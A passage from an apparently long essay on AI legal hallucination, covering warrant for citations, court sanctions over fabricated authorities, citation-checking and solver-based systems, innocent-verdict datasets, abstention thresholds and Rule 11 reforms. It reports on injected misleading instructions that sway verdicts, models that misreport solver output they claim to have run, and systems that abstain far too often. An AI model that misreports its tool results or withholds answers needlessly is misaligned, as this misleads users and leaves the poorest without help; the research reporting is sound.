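For Article 4, $s$ is 1 July and $t$ is 10 May, so the condition fails. The comparison is easy once someone has chosen the right $t$, but a program that used the date of the prosecutor's question would get Anna's case wrong.

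Sometimes the later text does apply, as with the French exception for milder provisions. Suppose Ben damaged a fence in May, when Article 2 carried up to two years in prison, and the town cut the maximum to one year before his trial. Under the French rule, the court would apply the new maximum. A program would therefore have to fetch every version in force between the act and the final judgment, and someone would have to decide which is mildest. That is easy when the only change is from two years to one, but much harder if the new version replaces a short prison sentence with a heavy fine and a ten-year driving ban.

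The date of the act can be a legal question, since an offence that lasts for months may begin before an amendment and end after it. Rules of court procedure often apply from the day they take effect, even in cases about earlier conduct. A single criminal case may therefore need one date for the offence and another for the appeal deadline. Courts can also strike down a provision whose text remains in the printed code, so the register must record their decisions as well as the legislature's.

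### Place, rank and conditions

The territory where a provision applies is easy to store. A program with that information could have rejected the Welsh coronavirus regulations in English cases. But it could not always determine where an act took place, for example when someone in Wales emails a threat to someone in England.

Citations to the wrong jurisdiction also occur alongside other errors. In one 2025 motion, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found eight instances in which two lawyers had cited authorities that did not support their claims, came from the wrong jurisdiction or did not contain the quoted words. An existence check would have caught only the wrong quotations.

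The rank a provision needs depends on the claim it is cited to support. Since French regulations can create only petty offences, a regulation might support a charge for a petty offence but not for a more serious one. A program can store whether a text is a statute or a regulation, but someone still has to decide whether a regulation stays within the powers its statute grants.

Whether a provision's conditions match the facts is easy to confuse with whether its text supports a claim. If Ben takes a bicycle and means to keep it, the conditions of Article 1 match the facts. But if a system then says that Article 1 requires at least five years in prison, and the article sets no minimum, the article does not support the claim. A system can also describe a provision accurately when the provision does not apply. The statement "Article 1 punishes taking things with intent to keep them" is accurate,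 but the article does not govern Anna's ride.

| Question | What a database can settle | What needs legal judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Date | When each version took effect and ended | Which date counts, and which version is milder |
| Place | Which territory the provision covers | Where the act took place, and whether foreign law applies |
| Rank | Whether the text is a statute, a regulation or only guidance | Which rank the claim needs, and whether a regulation is valid |
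| Conditions | Facts in official records, such as a date of birth | Intentions, vague terms and disputed evidence |
| Support | Whether quoted words are in the text | Whether the text means what the claim says it means |

### Hallucination as a failure of warrant

Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, combine these questions into one standard. They argue that researchers should judge legal hallucination as a failure of warrant, meaning that the law does not license the claim. Their relation $W(c, a, k)$ connects a claim $c$, an authority $a$ and a legal context $k$. The authority may be a statute, a case or a note that the system found none. The context includes the jurisdiction, the court, the date, the stage of the proceedings and the kind of user. In symbols, their definition is

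$$W(c,a,k) = \mathrm{Exists}(a) \wedge \mathrm{Supports}(a,c) \wedge \mathrm{Applies}(a,k) \wedge \mathrm{Current}(a,k) \wedge \mathrm{Status}(a,c)$$

The last condition is that the authority has the legal force the system attributes to it. A dissenting judge's opinion, for example, may be worth citing, but not as binding law. The definition covers only consequential claims, meaning those that could change what a user does if they turned out to be false.

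In the main example, someone who has lost a federal civil case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. The system answers yes and cites Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure. That rule is real, concerns appeals in civil cases, and sets a 30-day deadline. But Rule 4(a)(1)(B) allows 60 days when a party is the United States or a federal agency, such as the department. The 30-day rule therefore does not apply here, and the answer lacks warrant.

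In the example, judgment was entered on 1 May 2026, so the 60 days end on 30 June. A user who trusted the system's 30-day answer might give up in early June, with weeks left to appeal. If the opponent were a private company, 30 days would be right, and a 60-day answer could cause the user to miss the deadline.

Some existing tests would miss this error. *LegalHalBench* scores whether a cited statute is relevant, and the 30-day rule is relevant to appeal deadlines. *CitaLaw* compares sentences with their citations, so it could pass the true sentence "Rule 4(a)(1)(A) sets a 30-day deadline" even though the advice based on it is wrong. Reading the cited rule more carefully might not help either, because the answer to the user's question is in the next paragraph, which the system did not cite.

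To test their labels, Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote six questions and three answers to each. For each question, one answer stated the usual rule, one refused to help, and one gave only what the law supported. They extracted and labelled 42 pairs of claims and authorities from the 18 answers. All 18 answers passed on existence, but five of the six that stated the usual rule failed on warrant. One of these said that the test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* still governs abortion restrictions, although the Supreme Court has overruled that decision. The one that passed was the 30-day answer to someone whose opponent really was a private company.

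The pilot shows that the labels can be applied and that an answer can pass on existence but fail on warrant. It does not measure how common such failures are, because Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote the wrong answers themselves and tested no AI system. It also does not establish that other lawyers would assign the same labels. Taranukhin and Shwartz want a larger test with real systems and two annotators, and accept that their case would be weaker if warrant labels rarely changed the results.

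Their treatment of dates may also need an extra field for criminal law, because a criminal case needs at least the date of the act and the date of the decision. They require an authority to be current on "the date of analysis". If that means September, when the prosecutor asks about Anna, the new Article 4 passes the check. If it means 10 May, the article fails, but the record would also miss a milder law enacted in June.

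### Does nonexistence need its own threshold?

Taranukhin and Shwartz describe the invention of cases as "the simplest failure, not the whole problem". It is also the easiest to check. With a complete register, a program can look up a provision almost instantly, whereas they estimate that experts would need 125 to 250 hours to label 250 questions for warrant. They also point out that a citation can be partly invented, because the document may be real while the cited paragraph or quotation is not.

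Invented provisions are easy to check for, which is a good reason to set a stricter standard for them. A developer can aim for none, since a lookup can catch nonexistent article numbers before the user sees them. No developer can promise to eliminate unsupported claims, because lawyers disagree about what some provisions support. Taranukhin and Shwartz label such disputed claims separately as "unsettled". A single threshold for both errors would either allow too many invented provisions or be impossible to meet for unsupported claims.

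Their proposed summary score hides this difference:

$$\text{weighted error} = \frac{\text{weight of claims that are unsupported, overbroad or out of scope}}{\text{weight of all consequential claims}}$$

The weights reflect how much harm a false claim could do. Suppose two answers each make ten claims of equal weight, and nine are good. The tenth claim in the first answer relies on an invented provision, while the tenth in the second overstates a real one. Both answers have an error of 10%. A developer who saw only the score could not tell that a simple lookup would have fixed the first answer.

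In practice the disagreement is fairly small. Taranukhin and Shwartz list nonexistence as one of eight failure modes and want developers to report results by category. They also propose vetoes, under which an answer that presents an unsupported deadline as settled law gets no credit for how it handles a high-risk question. A veto on invented provisions would fit easily into this scheme.

A separate threshold can be justified even if invented provisions are no more harmful than stretched ones. The main danger is that a vendor might advertise a perfect existence score as proof of reliability. Zero invented provisions is a sensible minimum for a legal tool, but buyers would still need separate results on warrant.

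### Real cases, false claims

A dispute in Delaware's Court of Chancery over advance payment of legal fees shows how an invented quotation can turn into an unsupported claim. The judge, Lori Will, described the events in her 1 July order in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (2026).

On 22 January 2026 the plaintiffs filed a brief that contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The defendants pointed this out five days later. The next day the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted that he had used generative AI to revise the text without verifying the citations, and filed a corrected brief. The corrected brief still contained the false statements of law, but without the quotation marks. When the defendants objected again, he replied that the authorities "are real" and "support the arguments advanced".

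One of them was *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, a real Delaware decision from 2002. The corrected brief cited it for the principle that people who manage a company for others almost always have personal financial stakes aligned with the company's. Will found no such principle in the decision, which concerns the use of company money for personal benefit.

A program could have caught the invented quotations by searching the cited decisions for the quoted words. Once the correction deleted the quotation marks, the program would have had no quotation to search for and would have reported *Perconti* as found. The correction therefore made the brief harder to check without making its account of the law more accurate. Deleting the quotation marks around an invented quotation from a statute would have the same effect.

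The court's Rule 11 requires a lawyer's legal contentions to be "warranted by existing law", which covers both errors. As Will wrote, a fictitious citation is not existing law. *Perconti* exists, but it does not warrant the claim about financial stakes.

Will decided the fee dispute in the plaintiffs' favour on 2 February, and the false claims did not change that result. On 13 November she ordered their lawyer to pay $2,500, according to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026).

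The Delaware Court of Chancery (2025) had dealt with both errors in a single motion the year before. The motion quoted a sentence about delaying the exchange of evidence and attributed it to a real decision, but the judge could not find the sentence in that decision or any other. The motion also cited a second real decision to support an order to hand over evidence, although that decision was about whether to dismiss a lawsuit. A search for the quoted words would expose the first error, but finding the second required knowing what the cited decision was about.

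### Can software find misrepresented authorities?

*Who Checks the Citations?*, from June 2026, tests whether AI systems can do this reading. It uses 1,000 excerpts from US appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers could have used ChatGPT, with errors planted in half of them. One planted error changed a statement that certain rules could not support a claim of retaliatory dismissal into one about "any private policies" under Kansas law. The collection also includes 300 statements by language models about what a case had decided. The final test used 390 items from this collection.

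The checking agent could search the web and a free database of court decisions. It kept a list of every citation, quotation and claim, marked each as correct, hallucinated or pending, and updated the list after every step. It had up to 30 steps per excerpt. The researchers also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with similar search tools.

| Checker | Errors found | Warnings that were right |
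|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, without the agent | 58.2% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5, with the agent | 84.4% | 40.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the agent | 66.9% | 16.9% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 76.1% |

With the agent, GPT-5 found 83.2% of the misrepresented authorities, 95.2% of the misquotations and 52.8% of the wrong page references. The paper's introduction describes the agent as struggling with all three, which doesn't fit the 95.2% result for misquotations. Wrong page references were the hardest to find, partly because many decisions in free databases lack page numbers.

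The result for misrepresentation probably overstates performance somewhat. Of the 300 statements by language models, only 42 were correct, so a checker that flagged every statement would have been right 86% of the time. In a real brief, accurate claims should greatly outnumber false ones.

That difference also affects how many of the warnings are right. About a quarter of the citations in the full collection contained an error. If only one in twenty did, and the checkers otherwise performed as before, roughly 10% of GPT-5's warnings would be right and about a third of Claude Code's. A law clerk might accept nine false alarms for each real error in a short motion, but few would have time to check the false alarms in the longest brief collected, which had more than 1,000 citations.

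Some of the false alarms came from gaps in the database. Of the 132 correct citations in the test that the database lacked, Gemini flagged 65.9% as hallucinated. GPT-5 flagged 25.0% and confirmed others by searching elsewhere. The agents also found more than ten genuine citation errors that human lawyers had made in the original briefs, so they can already help as a second check. Models released since then may do better.

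The test covers only case citations. Statutes are shorter than cases, so comparing a claim with the cited text should be easier. But a statute's exceptions are often in another paragraph or another act, as with the 60-day deadline, so a checker has to read more than the cited text.

### Testing a judgment with a solver

A different approach is to translate each provision's conditions into logic and test them against the facts, as the British Nationality Act program did in the 1980s. The obstacle then was the labour of translating statutes by hand. *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes LexGuard, a system built for Chinese law in which language models do most of the translating. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, then tests the result.

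Each rule has the form

$$\text{conditions of the article} \wedge \text{conditions of the clause} \rightarrow \text{penalty range}$$

In Anna's case, the system would work roughly as follows:

1. A language model translates Article 1 into conditions, including that the person took another's movable thing and meant to keep it. The system checks the translation for contradictions and tries it on cases with known outcomes.
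2. One AI agent reads the case file as a prosecutor and another reads it as a defence lawyer. Each lists the relevant facts, linked to passages in the file, and proposes provisions.
3. The solver compares the facts with the conditions. Anna took the bicycle but did not mean to keep it, so the solver rejects Article 1.
4. If the agents list contradictory facts, the solver identifies the conflict and the agents go back to the file.

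Chen and colleagues compared LexGuard with its underlying model, GPT-5.2, on Chinese court cases. For provisions that define particular offences, 81.0% of LexGuard's choices were correct, compared with 70.7% for GPT-5.2 alone. But LexGuard found 77.1% of the correct provisions, while GPT-5.2 found 81.1%. The solver seems to reject real provisions that do not fit, as an applicability check should, but it also rejects a few that do. Both systems were much worse at choosing general provisions, which apply across many offences. Only 34.0% of LexGuard's choices of general provisions were correct.

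The size of the overall gain is less certain. On F1, a score that penalises both wrong and missed provisions, LexGuard reached 79.0% for particular offences. GPT-5.2 alone scored 75.5% in the main comparison but 69.9% in a second experiment on the same collection of cases, so the improvement is between 3.5 and 9.1 percentage points. In the second experiment, LexGuard without its solver scored 61.0%, below GPT-5.2 alone. The debating agents apparently help only when the solver tests their proposals.

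LexGuard did best on provisions that are easily confused, such as theft and fraud. It picked exactly the right ones in 88.7% of relevant cases, compared with 58.6% for GPT-5.2. Most of the gain came from missing fewer correct provisions (9.7% against 39.4%). It also chose a similar but wrong provision less often (1.6% against 6.4%). LexGuard's three percentages match 55, 6 and 1 cases out of 62 to two decimal places, so the sample may have been as small as 62 cases. Even then, the difference from GPT-5.2 would be too large to attribute to chance, provided that both systems faced similar cases.

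Chen and colleagues also changed the facts so that a different provision applied, for instance by making an intentional act negligent. LexGuard scored 0.81 out of 1 on these cases and GPT-5.2 scored 0.72. In another test, they kept the relevant facts the same but added distractions, such as an inapplicable statute, an invented authority or an instruction to reach a particular verdict. These attacks succeeded 49.9% of the time against LexGuard and 56.3% against GPT-5.2. A solver evidently gives only limited protection against misleading material in the input.

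LexGuard costs only about 8 cents and takes about 107 seconds per case. Its more serious limits are in the translation. It handles statutes but not case law, and it assumes that each provision has one definite reading, so it cannot represent terms that legislators left vague on purpose. As with the Aethis rule engine, an exception missing from the encoded rules is also missing from the result.

Errors in the facts can also cause the solver to reach a wrong result. Suppose the prosecuting agent reads that Anna rode the bicycle for an hour and records that she meant to keep it, and the defence agent doesn't object. Every condition of Article 1 then appears to hold, and the solver approves the theft charge even though its logic is correct.

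## Can a system say that no provision applies?

If the agents record Anna's intention correctly, the solver rejects Article 1, and Articles 2 and 3 do not fit either. Under the principle of legality, the court must then acquit her. A classifier without a "no offence" option cannot return this result, and a court that follows it will convict Anna without a legal basis, even though the article it selects is real.

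A court first needs to know whether any provision applies, and a confidence score does not settle this. Many classifiers convert their scores into percentages that add up to 100% across the listed provisions, so a 90% score for Article 1 means only that it fits better than Articles 2 and 3.

### Models that saw only convictions

In charge prediction, a model reads the facts of a criminal case and predicts the charge. *Beyond Guilt* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that the usual Chinese datasets contained only guilty verdicts. Models trained on them learned to assign a charge to every input. General chatbots don't have to name a charge, and on Alrajeh's trap questions they often answered correctly that no article applied.

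To test the specialised models, Zhang and colleagues built LJPIV, short for "legal judgment prediction with innocent verdicts". They took three collections of Chinese criminal cases and rewrote a random half of the cases so that the defendant was innocent:

1. A language model picked out the sentences that bear on guilt, so that the rest of the case could stay as it was.
2. The software retrieved the relevant law, and a language model rewrote those sentences to remove a condition for conviction.
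3. The model checked the new version for contradictions. Five legal annotators then inspected random samples over five rounds and corrected the faulty ones.

The changes follow a three-step test from German criminal law. A court asks whether the act meets the elements of the offence, whether something such as self-defence justified it, and whether the defendant can be held responsible. For example, illegal logging requires at least 10 cubic metres of timber, and in one rewritten case the defendant felled only 3. In three of every five innocent cases, including Anna's, the act does not meet the elements of the offence. In the other two, the act was justified or the defendant cannot be held responsible.

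Some of the innocent labels look wrong. Zhang and colleagues treat deaf, mute or blind defendants as not responsible, but Article 19 of China's Criminal Law only lets courts reduce or waive the punishment of deaf-mute or blind offenders. This should affect only a small share of the cases.

The main test set has 560 cases, half of them innocent. The best of three Chinese legal models, DISC-LawLLM, named the right charge in 61% of the guilty cases and recognised none of the innocent ones. Qwen2-7B, a small general model, improved a great deal with training:

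| Method with Qwen2-7B | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Asked for a verdict | 29.8% |
| Also told to consider innocence | 35.2% |
| Asked about the three steps separately | 50.7% |
| Trained on 1,120 LJPIV cases | 82.7% |
| Trained on the same cases, step by step | 87.0% |

A program that acquitted everyone would score 50%. On 80 cases from another collection, the two trained versions scored only 52.5% and 56.3%. Much of what they learned therefore did not transfer to these cases.

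### Tests with real acquittals

Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, collected 3,412 real Korean judgments, including 2,121 acquittals. A model trained on LJPIV returned guilty verdicts more often in the acquittals (82.9%) than in the convictions (49.9%).

Jeong and Lee blame artificial clues in the rewritten cases. In one, a man chokes his wife to stop her from jumping off a building, then locks her in so that nobody can hurt her. A model can learn to acquit when a story is this odd, but real acquittals rarely involve such odd stories. The move from Chinese to Korean cases probably also contributed.

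Their own system has the same language model play both judge and defence lawyer. At each of the three steps, the lawyer argues for the defendant before the judge decides. With Qwen-2.5-7B, this cut wrongful convictions from 84.5% to 16.7% of innocent defendants, but raised wrongful acquittals from 10.0% to 31.3% of guilty ones. With GPT-4.1-mini, wrongful convictions fell only from 59.7% to 58.5%.

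Many of the Korean acquittals rest on weak evidence. Anna's case is different because even perfect evidence of her ride would not make it an offence. Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026) distinguish between these reasons in *The Cases LJP Never Sees*. Chinese courts have acquitted fewer than 0.1% of defendants in public prosecutions since 2010, partly because prosecutors drop doubtful cases before trial. Lu and colleagues therefore used 4,630 decisions by prosecutors and asked models to choose among four outcomes: prosecution, insufficient evidence, no criminal liability, and guilt that does not call for punishment.

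The best F1 score for "no criminal liability" was 0.61, compared with 0.83 for "insufficient evidence". Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.56 on "no criminal liability", Claude Opus 4.6 0.35 and GPT-5.4 0.30. These scores are low partly because such cases are rare in the collection, so a few false positives can outnumber the correct identifications. On a sample of 100 cases with equal numbers of each outcome, Gemini scored 0.85.

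Training a model on more cases with no criminal liability does not necessarily teach it to recognise them. Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for correct decisions and raised the share of "no criminal liability" cases in its training data to 55%. The model then found 43% of such cases in the test, up from 27%, but only 10% of its "no criminal liability" answers were right, down from 42%.

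### "None applies" and "cannot tell"

A system that cites law needs three possible answers. Let $R$ be its list of offences in force when the act took place:

- **A provision applies:** the facts meet every condition of some provision in $R$.
- **No provision applies:** every provision in $R$ has at least one condition that the facts fail, and $R$ is complete.
- **Cannot tell:** neither of these has been established.

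An empty search result alone never justifies the conclusion that no provision applies. If the prosecutor searches the town's code for "bicycle", nothing comes up, because Article 1 uses the term "movable thing". The search would return nothing even if someone had stolen a bicycle.

| What the system has established | Justified answer |
|---|---|
| A search for "bicycle" found nothing | Cannot tell |
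| None of the three articles fits, but there may be others | Cannot tell |
| None of the three fits, and the town has confirmed that they were its whole criminal law on 10 May | No provision applies |
| The list is complete, but the file does not show whether Anna meant to keep the bicycle | Cannot tell |

In the last situation the court still has to decide, and it would acquit Anna because the prosecutor had not proved her intention. The system should not present this acquittal as a gap in the code.

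STARA goes through a state's code provision by provision, so it comes closer to justifying "no provision applies" than a search engine that returns the ten best matches.

Developers' instructions to a model can blur the difference between finding no applicable provision and there being none. *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026), a study of tax law, includes a test prompt with the instruction to treat the statute excerpt as "complete and controlling". This is a sensible way to create a closed world for a test, but it would be dangerous in a research tool, where the excerpt contains only what the search found.

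Zhou and colleagues instructed their legal agents to search the web or "draw a conclusion" if law searches on a disputed point failed more than twice. An agent following this instruction could turn an empty result into a legal answer. Xu and colleagues gave better instructions for their questions on Canadian statutes, requiring the model to decide whether the material could settle the question and, if not, to name the missing fact, definition or outside text.

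Models often fail to detect that a provision is missing. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) used 3,395 multiple-choice questions on South Korean fire-safety law, each of which requires two linked provisions. For example, one provision compares a floor's openings with its "floor area", and another explains how to measure that area. When the researchers withheld the second provision, the correct choice was "cannot be determined". Four open models chose it 43% to 54% of the time, and GPT-4o chose it 72% of the time. With both provisions, the five models answered 79% to 86% of the questions correctly.

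Some answers marked wrong may have been legally correct, since a model can reproduce a definition from its training that it was not given in the question. But the user could not have told such a definition from a guess. Extra training on legal texts made two Qwen models better at answering when they were given both provisions, but worse at detecting when one was missing.

### Does the text leave the point open?

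A system must also recognise when a document leaves a point unsettled. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on confidentiality agreements. Each example pairs a passage $P$ from a contract with a statement $H$. The passage establishes $H$ if $P$ and "not $H$" cannot both be true, contradicts $H$ if $P$ and $H$ cannot both be true, and otherwise leaves $H$ open.

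The researchers relabelled 400 examples from an existing collection by this strict standard. Eighty-nine examples that the original labels had treated as settled became "open". The researchers then added slightly altered statements, bringing the total to 610.

Five language models first classified the examples directly. Each model then translated the passages and statements into logic, and Z3, an SMT solver, worked out the answer. The table shows two opposite errors, as percentages of all examples.

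| Model | Direct: open point treated as established | Direct: established point treated as open | Solver: open point treated as established | Solver: established point treated as open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.3 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.1 | 9.8 | 1.1 | 21.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.4 | 6.5 | 8.2 | 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 25.9 | 1.3 | 12.6 | 14.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.4 | 4.2 | 11.3 | 27.3 |

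About 48% of the examples were open. When the models answered directly, they therefore treated between a quarter and nearly two thirds of the open points as established. The solver made this error less often with every model, but it left more established points undecided. For Claude and Llama, the solver's error types do not add up to its overall error rate, so the figures in those two rows are approximate.

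The solver was more accurate overall only with Claude (74.5% against 63.1%). With the other models, the translation was part of the problem, since 6% to 29% of their programs were still unusable after three rounds of repairs.

Under the strict standard, the language models also score lower than a lawyer might rate them. One passage covers all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed". Wang and colleagues treat it as an open question whether this includes spoken information, although most lawyers would probably say that it does. Inferring what a text leaves unstated is often right with contracts but much riskier with a criminal charge, where a model that assumed Anna's unstated intention would classify her borrowing of a bicycle as theft.

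Wang and colleagues also asked the models to run the solver themselves and report the result. Between 15% and 53% of the reported answers did not match what the solver produced when the researchers ran it. A legal tool should therefore display the solver's own output.

### When is silence cheaper than a citation?

Let $p$ be the probability that a system's best citation is right, $W$ the cost of a wrong citation to the user, and $S$ the cost of getting no citation. If a right citation costs nothing, citing costs $(1-p)W$ on average. The system should cite only if

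$$(1-p)\,W < S, \quad \text{which means } p > 1 - \frac{S}{W}$$

The following numbers are invented. For both users, $S$ is the price of an hour's research or a consultation. The lawyer checks every citation, so a wrong one mostly wastes time. The lay user will probably rely on a wrong citation and might miss a deadline.

| | Lawyer who checks | Lay user |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of no citation, $S$ | $200 | $200 |
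| Cost of a wrong citation, $W$ | $400 | $4,000 |
| Cite only if $p$ is above | 50% | 95% |
| Average cost of citing when $p$ is 80% | $80 | $800 |

At 80%, the system should give the lawyer the citation and tell the lay user that it is unsure. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) applies a similar idea to tax returns. It prices an automated tax assistant by the cost of its errors and lets the assistant pass difficult returns to a human expert for a fixed fee.

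Demir uses the same trade-off to compare whole systems. His score is $k$ times the number of wrong citations plus the number of unnecessary reviews, where $k$ is how many times worse a wrong citation is. On its own, Gemini 3.8 Flash picked a wrong holding in 18.4% of passages and sent 3.0% to a person unnecessarily. Demir then accepted its answer only when a decision model from Perplexity agreed. Wrong holdings fell to 9.4%, and unnecessary reviews rose to 12.7%. The two arrangements cost the same when

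$$18.4k + 3.0 = 9.4k + 12.7, \quad \text{which gives } k \approx 1.08$$

The second opinion is therefore worthwhile if a wrong citation is even 10% worse than an unnecessary review. When $k$ is 10, the best arrangement for most pairs of models sent more than half of the passages to a person and cut wrong holdings to about 2% or less. Demir knows of no measurement of $k$ for legal research.

The rule also needs a trustworthy $p$, which the models' own confidence ratings in Alrajeh's test did not provide.

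### Too much caution

A 95% threshold would leave many lay users without an answer, and they are often the people least able to get one elsewhere. A tenant who cannot afford a lawyer may lose a home, while a lawyer who gets no citation can look one up. If silence costs the lay user in the table $2,000 instead of $200, the threshold falls from 95% to 50%. Developers who set $S$ too low will build systems that withhold answers their poorest users need.

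Some systems do abstain far too often. The most cautious decision model in Demir's test, Jev, answered "none" for 26.2% of the passages where the right holding was available. With Jeong and Lee's defence lawyer added, the model trained on LJPIV acquitted 99.6% of the guilty defendants in one set of Chinese cases, though it would have scored almost perfectly on a test that counted only wrongful convictions.

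Training can discourage both mistakes. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, built pairs of good and bad answers from 100 questions on criminal law in Victoria, Australia. An attempt to answer ranks above an abstention when the search results contain the necessary passage, and below it when the researchers have removed that passage and related ones. This avoids penalising every abstention, as some rewards do. Training on these pairs and general ones improved models' accuracy in picking the better of two answers by up to 25.6 percentage points.

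A system that declines to cite a provision can still help. It could show the prosecutor Article 1 as the closest match and point out that someone must check whether Anna meant to keep the bicycle. It could also answer in general terms, since three of the models in Liao's test were about as accurate without article numbers as with them.

Wrongly answering "no provision applies" can be seriously harmful when someone asks before acting. The town's new Article 4 punishes unauthorised vehicle use from 1 July. A system whose copy of the code dates from June might tell a user in July that no provision forbids borrowing a neighbour's bicycle, and the user might then commit an offence. If the system answered that it could not tell because its copy was out of date, the user would only have to call the town clerk.

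## Who answers for an invented provision?

If a user in Anna's town borrows a bicycle in July because an outdated system found no provision against it, the user answers for the offence. Ignorance of the law is rarely a defence, and bad advice from software seldom changes that. Lawyers, prosecutors and judges also answer for what they sign, whichever tool drafted it. But the rules that govern them were mostly written for bad arguments, and apply unevenly to citations of law that doesn't exist.

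### Lawyers and Rule 11

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who files a document in a US federal civil case, with or without a lawyer, certifies that its legal contentions "are warranted by existing law" or by a serious argument for changing the law. They certify this to the best of their knowledge and belief, after an inquiry that was reasonable in the circumstances.

The wording covers contentions, and a citation merely supports one. So what happens if a lawyer cites invented authority for a correct point of law?

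This question arose in a dispute over a change to the medicines covered by the US military's health programme. In December 2025 a government lawyer filed a brief that he had drafted with generative AI and not checked. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina's *Amended Order* (2026), the brief attributed phrases such as "mere allegations" to a real decision that does not contain them. It also wrongly claimed that another decision had upheld a refusal to consider extra evidence. FindLaw reports that the opponent also found invented wording attributed to federal regulations, which would make those citations fabricated provisions.

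Magistrate Judge Robert Numbers publicly reprimanded the lawyer under the court's inherent authority to punish abuse of its process. He did not rely on Rule 11 because he considered the legal contentions valid, even though the quotations were fabricated and the holdings misstated. He noted that some courts have used Rule 11 in similar cases.

Rule 11 can be read more strictly, because the lawyer also certifies having first made a reasonable inquiry, and someone who looked up none of the quotations can hardly have done that. Numbers's reading fits the words of the rule better, but it leaves an odd gap, because a lawyer who guesses the law correctly can attach any citation to it without making the contention unwarranted.

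Rodriguez (2026), in *Harboring No Hallucinations*, finds that courts apply Rule 11 inconsistently to AI errors. Some judges have imposed no sanction on lawyers who unwittingly cited invented cases, while others treat even an unintentional citation as a clear violation. In the cases he collected, individual fines ranged from $250 to $7,500. He thinks such sanctions have failed to deter lawyers, who save time and money by not checking their citations.

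Rodriguez proposes removing the rule's safe harbour for hallucinations. The safe harbour requires an opponent who wants sanctions to first give the lawyer 21 days to withdraw or correct the document. Removing it makes sense for invented authority, since there is nothing to discuss and the delay mostly lets a careless lawyer do the checking after getting caught. It makes less sense for real authority, because two competent lawyers can disagree about whether a decision supports a claim, and the 21 days let them settle it without a fight over sanctions. His hallmarks of hallucination include nonexistent cases, overruled cases and real cases that do not support the claim, so his amendment would have to say which of these the safe harbour would no longer cover.

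### Florida's separate promise

Florida's state courts have closed the gap that Numbers found. In the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026), an opinion of 28 May, the court added a new item to what every signer of a filing represents. The list in Rule 2.515(d)(2) now reads, in outline:

- (A) they have read the document;
- (B) as far as they know and believe, it is well founded;
- (C) its purpose is not delay;
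- (D) "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited."

The rule took effect on 15 June 2026, and the court accepted comments until 11 August. After notice and a hearing, a judge may reprimand the signer, strike the document, award costs, find contempt or dismiss the case. The rule covers every citation, whether or not AI produced it. It replaces differing local orders on disclosing AI use, and a companion order forbids Florida's courts to impose their own disclosure requirements.

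Item (B) depends on the signer's belief, but item (D) has no such qualification. On a literal reading of item (D), a lawyer who honestly trusted a false citation has still made a false representation, although the judge may decide not to punish it. This standard is demanding, but it is reasonable when the question is whether a provision exists, because anyone can look up a citation.

The meaning of "accurately cited" is less clear. It surely covers the number and the quoted wording. The court did not define the phrase, so it is an open question whether a real provision must also support the claim. In its explanation, the court mentioned only inaccurate content and invented authorities. If the town had this rule and the prosecutor quoted Article 1 word for word against Anna, the quotation would probably satisfy (D). The objection would have to be that the charge lacked good grounds, which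 falls under (B) and depends on what the prosecutor believed.

| The filing contains | Rule 11, read as Numbers reads it | Florida's rule |
|---|---|---|
| An invented authority for a correct point of law | No unwarranted contention | Breach of (D) |
| An invented authority for a false point of law | Breach, if no serious argument supports the point | Breach of (D), and perhaps of (B) |
| A real authority, quoted correctly, that does not govern the case | Breach, if no serious argument supports applying it | Possible breach of (B), and of (D) on a broad reading |

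The day after the Florida opinion, Barksdale, a federal magistrate judge in Jacksonville, asked the federal rules committee to follow it. *Rules Suggestion* (Barksdale, 2026) would add a fifth item to the Rule 11 certification, that "the legal authorities exist and are accurately cited." The wording is nearly the same as Florida's, but the effect would be weaker because the opening phrase about knowledge, belief and reasonable inquiry applies to all five items. A lawyer who had made a reasonable search could therefore be wrong without breaking the rule.

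The committee was due to consider her proposal in October 2026, according to The Law Reporters' *US Judge Urges Nationwide Rule to Curb Fake AI-generated Case Citations*. Two federal judges in Florida had already added similar requirements through standing orders (Barnes & Thornburg, *Federal Judge Proposes Rule 11 Amendment to Address Generative AI*). In April, a Connecticut committee proposed a rule aimed specifically at AI, with sanctions that could end a case (Sawicki, 2026, *Conn. Court Rule Would Make Lawyers Verify All AI Citations*).

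Both magistrate judges made small citation errors of their own. Judge Barksdale's suggestion places the certification in Rule 11(a), but it is in 11(b). Judge Numbers quotes the words about existing law as 11(b)(3), but they are in 11(b)(2), and 11(b)(3) is about facts. Neither error could mislead anyone, because the judges set out the text they meant. Both citations would still fail a strict reading of "accurately cited", so courts will have to forgive trivial mistakes under the new wording, as they have long done with miscited statutes in indictments.

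Much of the burden will fall on people without lawyers. They account for about 60% of the American cases in Charlotin's database, by UNC Law Library's count in June 2026. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, provisionally attributes 64% of his British entries to people without lawyers and 18% to lawyers and law firms. Florida's rule imposes the same requirement on both groups. Most people can search for a statute's title, but they often can't judge whether the statute governs their dispute, which is another reason to read (D) narrowly.

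### Prosecutors who cite imaginary cases

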